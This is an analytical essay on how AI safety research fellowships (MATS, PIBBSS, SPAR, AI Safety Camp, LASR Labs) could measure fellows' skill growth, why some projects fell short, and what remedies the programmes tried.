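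*Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, by Feldon, Litson and colleagues, measured growth by marking students' work repeatedly. Each year for four years, 336 biology PhD students at 53 American universities submitted a piece of research writing that they had to write alone. Two raters, who did not know whose work they were reading, scored each piece on twelve skills, including forming testable hypotheses, choosing controls and thinking of other explanations for a result. The raters agreed closely, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.97.

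Only about 35% of the PhD students improved steadily over the four years, while the scores of just over half stayed flat or fell slightly. Their writing ranged from draft papers to exam answers, and this variation may have hidden some progress. Even so, if many PhD students show little measurable growth in four years, fellows' reports of clear improvement after ten weeks need checking against their work.

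A fellowship could run a shorter version. In the first week, each fellow would get an unfamiliar research question and a day to write a two-page proposal. In the last week, they would do the same with another question. Half the fellows would start with question A and half with question B, in case one is easier. Neither question should come from the fellow's own project, or the second proposal would mostly show how much they had learned about that project. Graders would see the proposals in random order, without names or dates.

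Grading the proposals of 60 fellows would take 120 hours, with two graders each spending half an hour on every proposal. If the changes in fellows' scores had a standard deviation of about 15 points out of 100, the standard error of the average change would be 15/√60, or about 2 points, so MATS could easily detect an average gain of 6 points.

Fellows might do better the second time just because they had practised the task. MATS could pay 60 applicants who narrowly missed a place to write the same two proposals, and subtract their average gain from the fellows' average gain. The standard error of that difference would be about 2.7 points. Fellows and applicants should also have the same AI tools both times, since a better model released in February could raise everyone's March scores.

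Proposals don't cover every skill. *Performance-based assessment of graduate student research skills* (Timmerman, Feldon and colleagues, 2013) found signs that students learn to use the literature and form testable hypotheses early, while data analysis and drawing conclusions seem to come later. A test of proposals alone might miss what a fellow learns from ten weeks of experiments. MATS could add a second task in which the fellow reads a finished experiment with a hidden flaw, such as a deception test that actually measures the length of the answers, and explains what they would check before believing the result. *Designing performance-based measures to assess the scientific thinking skills* sets out a five-step method, illustrated with chemistry undergraduates, that could help programmes write such tasks.

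### Did the project do the teaching?

Even a good test would show that fellows had improved but not why. When MATS asks fellows what they valued, they mostly name their mentors and peers. In winter 2023-24, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the rest chose their peers. The typical fellow considered seminars and workshops a small part of the value. Of the 72 alumni in MATS's 2024 survey, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part or a significant one, and 82% said the same of their peers.

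In summer 2023, 61% of fellows attributed at least half of the programme's value to their mentor, but individual estimates varied widely. One fellow said 90%, because talking through the research exposed slight misconceptions. Another said 10%, because the mentor raised ideas and objections they wouldn't have thought of. Rocket and colleagues noticed that fellows who gave their mentors more credit were more likely to have stopped seeing their publication record as an obstacle during the programme. Fellows who gave their mentors less credit were more likely to say they had become better at developing a theory of change. Mentors may have helped most with finishing a paper, and peers and staff with thinking about why the work mattered.

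MATS reports ratings for elements of its programme, but the research project isn't one of them. A fellow who learned from spending three weeks on a failed experiment had no obvious way to say so, and may have credited the mentor who explained the failure. The effects of the project and the people are hard to separate anyway, because the project gave people something to talk about. One summer fellow said that fellows discussed their research all day, warned each other about approaches that wouldn't work, and so improved their ideas perhaps three times as fast.

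The study of biology students somewhat supports the idea that people other than the main mentor do much of the teaching. Feldon and colleagues found no significant link between what advisers did and how their students' skills developed. But students in labs where postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a PhD) took an active part in discussions had about 4.2 times the odds of improving steadily. If a student without such postdocs had a 25% chance, a student with them would have a 58% chance. Simply having postdocs in the lab made no significant difference. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 11 times, and labs with active postdocs may be better in other ways, so the result is a reason to try the arrangement but doesn't prove that it works. In a fellowship, a mentor's more experienced collaborator could play the same part. One winter fellow was amazed at how much machine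 learning engineering they had learned from such a person in a short time.

The best evidence of the project's role in building skill comes from the extension review, in which MATS says fellows relied mostly on their projects to improve their technical skills and on mentors for feedback. They struggled more with research methods and the details of machine learning than with basic programming, and often solved these problems by trial and error. Most accepted this as a natural part of research, though some wanted more structured help. Trial and error can also waste time. In one case, new fellows were extending the work of an earlier fellow they had never met, and MATS thought an introduction could have saved them several weeks.

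A mentor can find out more about what the fellow is learning by keeping a record. Before each weekly meeting, the fellow writes down what they would do next and why, and the mentor writes their own answer before reading the fellow's. The answers will often differ in the second week. If they agree more by the tenth week, the fellow may have developed better taste or may only have learned to predict the mentor, so it helps to also record whose suggestion the mentor and fellow followed and whether it worked.

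## Where do the programmes' own reviews say projects fell short?

None of the programmes seems to have published a count of projects that turned out to be educational exercises. A count would require checking whether anybody used each result, and most reviews come out too early for that. When a reader of the summer 2023 retrospective by Rocket and colleagues asked which of that summer's research MATS valued most, the team replied that it could not judge a fellow's research until 3 to 12 months after the programme. Programmes do admit shortcomings less directly, and many of these admissions come from surveys of fellows and mentors.

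### Fellows without publications

At the end of the summer 2023 MATS programme, three quarters of fellows named their publication record as a career obstacle, more than at the start. The number fell during the following winter's programme, but over 60% still named it at the end.

Rocket and colleagues took the decline during the winter as a sign that fellows had concentrated on a publishable project "instead of pivoting repeatedly or working on unpublishable work", which they said matched their own impressions. Their interpretation implies that some summer projects were of little use to anyone outside the team, though they don't say how many.

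The survey is weak evidence for this because it asked about careers. Rocket and colleagues suggested other reasons for the summer rise. Fellows may have learned that publications mattered more than they had thought, or turned towards jobs that require them. A fellow with an excellent draft could also give the same answer as one who had produced nothing, because neither had published.

Fellows also had eight weeks for research in the summer and ten in the winter, and two extra weeks could help someone finish a project even if they pivoted just as often. The difference between the two cohorts' final figures, which was less than 15 percentage points, could also be due to chance. If 55 fellows answered each survey, the standard error of that difference would be about 9 points.

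MATS criticised some of the fellows more bluntly than their projects. After the summer, Rocket and colleagues wrote that some were unlikely ever to do alignment research valuable enough to justify mentoring them. They thought MATS could have identified these people with better applications.

Mentors seemed more positive. MATS asked them how strongly they supported each fellow's research continuing, where 5 meant they were on the fence and 10 meant they would be very disappointed if it stopped. They gave 94% of fellows at least 7. After a reader objected that people often treat 7 or 8 out of 10 as neutral, MATS reported that 28% of the ratings were 9 and 18% were 10, which leaves 48% at 7 or 8. One mentor replied that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, so a 7 could mean either enthusiasm or indifference. A mentor might also want research to continue because the fellow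 hasn't finished anything yet.

### Mentors who expected more

In winter 2023-24, mentors' progress on their own research agendas fell further short of their expectations than any other benefit. Slightly more mentors than expected felt they had helped new researchers and gained mentoring experience.

Rocket and colleagues mainly blamed the high hopes of first-time mentors, which is plausible because 16 of the 23 mentors were new to MATS. Comparing the answers of new and returning mentors would be an easy way to test this, but MATS didn't publish them separately.

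One mentor wrote that "the direct research output was less important overall than mentorship experience", though they thought a few unusual factors had contributed to this. They estimated that MATS had brought forward their development as a mentor by three to six months. They planned to take two or three interns that summer at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and without MATS they might have had the confidence to take only one or two. This comes close to calling the project a training exercise, although the clearer benefit was to the mentor, who found it harder to say how much their fellows had gained.

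Other mentors thought the research itself was the main benefit. One expected the projects from that winter to produce at least one high-impact paper at a top conference.

### Research that stayed private

PIBBSS gave the frankest account of its projects after its first fellowship, in summer 2022. It had paired 20 fellows from fields such as philosophy, neuroscience and physics with 14 mentors for 12 weeks. The organisers judged that at least 6 to 10 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, and were fairly happy with this. But they thought fellows had written up too little of it for others to read by the end of the fellowship, and called this one of the main things to improve, if not the main one.

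In a comment on the review, PIBBSS explained why much of the work had not been made public. Some teams wanted to develop it further, others had sent it to academic journals or conferences, and some had to consider whether publishing it could be harmful. A few projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's own research and might never lead to a public document. Such a project is useful if the mentor acts on what the fellow found, but an outsider can't distinguish it from one that failed.

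PIBBSS also compared the 18 projects by type. Half studied minds, agency or complex systems in general, and about half of those gained momentum. Five others applied ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to "prosaic" alignment (aligning systems built with today's machine learning methods). Their progress varied more, and mentors were less excited about them afterwards. The successful ones mostly came from fellows who already knew some machine learning.

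PIBBSS attributed the difference to vocabulary. A philosopher who studies agency already shares many concepts with alignment theorists, but a biologist who wants to explain how a neural network learns must first work out which parts of training resemble evolution. PIBBSS admitted that it hadn't taught fellows enough machine learning for that work. This suggests that an unfamiliar method and an unfamiliar subject may be too much for one 12-week project.

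PIBBSS reported that by 2024 its fellows were producing more work that was ready to publish. Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcomes gave them at least 7 out of 10. Fellows doing experiments still needed more technical support, and PIBBSS wanted to offer more help after the fellowship. The public review is short, and PIBBSS offers the full version to funders.

One of the 12 fellows listed for 2024 spent the programme studying AI safety to prepare to report on it as a journalist. The project was designed to educate the fellow, and its value depends on the articles that follow.

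### Programmes that say less about their projects

Like SPAR, AI Safety Camp is part-time and online, and participants join a project that someone else has proposed. One participant from the 2021-22 camp thought its projects were lower in quality than those at MATS, but noted that the people were also more junior and described the camp as closer to an early educational programme. The participant still wanted it to continue, partly because they guessed it cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS.

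When others questioned the camp's short list of papers, one of its organisers replied that most of the camp's value came from the skills participants gained. On this view, a weak project is disappointing but does not mean the programme failed. The camp does not aim for prestigious journals, and its organisers count about 50 research outputs when they include forum posts.

AI Safety Camp (2025) lists the results of the camp's tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025. They include published papers, resources for the community and grants for follow-up research. A grant is a useful sign that a funder thought the work worth continuing, but a list of outputs doesn't show why other projects produced less.

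SPAR does not seem to have published a review of its projects. Kairos mentions a "shallow retrospective" of all its programmes, which found around 80 people who went on to full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. Kairos had an AI agent search for past participants, and people then checked each match. This method would count someone who got a job after a poor project without showing that the project was poor.

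LASR Labs does not seem to have published a review of this kind either. It reports its results in its calls for applicants, where it has little reason to discuss papers that conferences rejected.

### Why projects fell short

Both PIBBSS and MATS describe unfinished write-ups, making these the best-documented cause of projects falling short. MATS extension fellows had little ready to publish after ten weeks. MATS noted that they tend to concentrate on hands-on tasks and that many would benefit from planning their projects around conference deadlines. Academic habits made the delay worse at PIBBSS, which suspected that fellows sometimes aimed for papers when a forum post would have reached readers sooner.

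Some projects probably also fell short because their questions were too large. Some mentors hoped for more than fellows could do in ten weeks, and a MATS fellow from summer 2023 said the programme had made them more realistic about research agendas, after they had perhaps started with ones that were "too grand". PIBBSS found that fellows with little research experience had a harder time and would have benefited from more structure.

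Pivots are harder to assess. MATS blamed repeated pivots but did not mention late ones. In streams where the mentor encouraged frequent pivots, the mentor may have accepted that a project might not produce a paper.

Fellows often got little help from their mentors. In summer 2023, about half of MATS fellows said their mentor discussed only the high-level details of the project. Rocket and colleagues noted that mentors only sometimes helped with technical problems such as debugging code, and that the coaching staff did not explicitly cover them. Of the fellows who used the coaching service, 55% thought their mentor would probably or definitely not give them more time if they asked. Mentors and fellows can also want different things. One fellow in the winter cohort realised too late that their mentor wanted them to write code and leave the high-level questions alone.

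But some fellows need very little mentoring. PIBBSS reports that a handful of its 2023 fellows worked without a mentor, and the organisers thought this went well. They allowed it only for people who had shown they could work independently and whose research direction excited the organisers. It therefore seems likely that a shortage of mentor time harms beginners most, who are also the most likely to choose too large a question.

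There is less evidence on part-time hours. PIBBSS warned that fellows with obligations to a university or employer could give less time to the project or choose a topic that suited their other work. The participant who compared AI Safety Camp with MATS was not surprised that a full-time, in-person programme had affected them more. Nobody has compared part-time and full-time fellows on similar projects, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from hours and how much from experience.

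Some projects may have failed because nobody was waiting for the result. No programme reports this, but it is a reasonable inference, since a fellow has less reason to finish a write-up that no reader has asked for. AI Safety Camp partly avoids the problem by having the person who proposes a project work on it too, so at least one person wants the answer, although that person may be fairly new to the field.

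### What the programmes tried

PIBBSS responded to its unpublished work by requiring more writing. In 2023, each fellow submitted a report at the start, middle and end of the fellowship on the research goal, plan, theory of change and any progress. Each report also included a "pre-mortem", in which the fellow imagines that the project has failed and asks why. A fellow who does this in week one might notice that the plan leaves no time for writing. The fellowship ended with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors.

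SPAR uses a similar remedy. Its call for mentors, *Mentor*, which had a July 2025 deadline, describes compulsory midterm and final reports and an optional poster session, so that both mentors and fellows have work to show from the project. LASR Labs requires papers, which take more work, but each team shares the writing. MATS offers selected fellows an extension, and research managers help them plan the extra time.

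| Remedy | Reported result | Why the effect is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Three reports and a symposium (PIBBSS, 2023) | More output, and of better quality | Fellows had about three more years of research experience than in 2022, and spent six weeks working together in person |
| Four-month extension (MATS, 2024) | Most fellows published something; equal shares fell short of, met and exceeded their own goals | MATS selected the fellows partly on their research plans, and no more than half answered each survey |
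| Compulsory reports (SPAR, 2025) | No published assessment | SPAR has not compared projects with and without them |
| Team papers (LASR Labs) | Papers accepted at major conferences and workshops | LASR Labs has not compared teams with individuals |

The case for the extension is the clearest, because it gives fellows who are halfway through a project the time they need. But fellows also had less support than before. Mentors met them less often, and some felt isolated. Alumni advised later fellows to plan for their mentor's absence and to find collaborators early. Fellows aiming for NeurIPS in 2024 also had only about seven weeks to finish, because the extension officially began on 1 April and papers were due on 22 May.

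Compulsory reports probably help too, though they can't guarantee a useful result. PIBBSS lists one of its 18 projects from 2023 as having no written work submitted, and marks only one as published, a paper on how liability law could make AI developers pay for the risks they create. Many of the others led to essays, research notes or experiments that outsiders can at least read and criticise, but this doesn't show that anyone used the work.

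Kairos now plans to hire research managers for SPAR to support newer or less experienced mentors. It also plans to follow up better with fellows after they finish and wants to put less effort into keeping costs such as compute low. These changes address several of the problems other programmes found, but SPAR is also growing. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 fellows in its next round, compared with 309 in autumn 2025, so the extra staff may do little more than keep support per fellow from falling.

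### What a failed project can be worth

One MATS mentor from winter 2023-24 argued that becoming a good researcher is partly about putting in many hours, "even if some of these hours go into projects that fail". This is more convincing for skills such as writing code and designing experiments, which a fellow practises whatever the outcome, than for research taste. A fellow who never learns why a project failed may make the same choice again.

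A disappointing result can also be useful to other researchers. A PIBBSS fellow in 2023 reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience don't carry over directly to interpretability, and that some may be no use there. Another fellow worked on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning about its current situation. The fellow looked for an algorithm with a particular list of properties. The algorithm they found lacks some important properties, but the project identified which properties conflict, so later researchers needn't look for an algorithm that has them all.

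Some fellows benefit most from learning that they should do other work. An invented example shows when this alone could justify a project. Suppose someone is about to start a PhD in AI safety and would leave after a year if it didn't suit them. A 12-week project that shows them beforehand that it wouldn't saves them 52 weeks. With no other benefit, the project saves time on average only if the chance of learning this is above 12/52, or about 23%. A part-time project of 130 hours takes just over three full-time weeks, so the chance needs to be only about 6%.

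This is a good argument for programmes like SPAR and AI Safety Camp, even if their projects are weaker. But ten hours a week may not show someone what the job is like. One 2023 PIBBSS fellow said the programme gave them a good sense of full-time alignment research, which would be hard to get from a part-time project.

The value of a failed project also depends on what the person would otherwise have done. One participant told AI Safety Camp's organisers that they regretted joining because they could have learned more by doing other things. A mentor can reduce that risk by agreeing with the fellow at the start on what the fellow should learn even if the experiment fails. If it fails, the fellow can spend the last two days writing down what they tried, what they found and why they stopped. The mentor can then give those notes to the next person who proposes the same idea.
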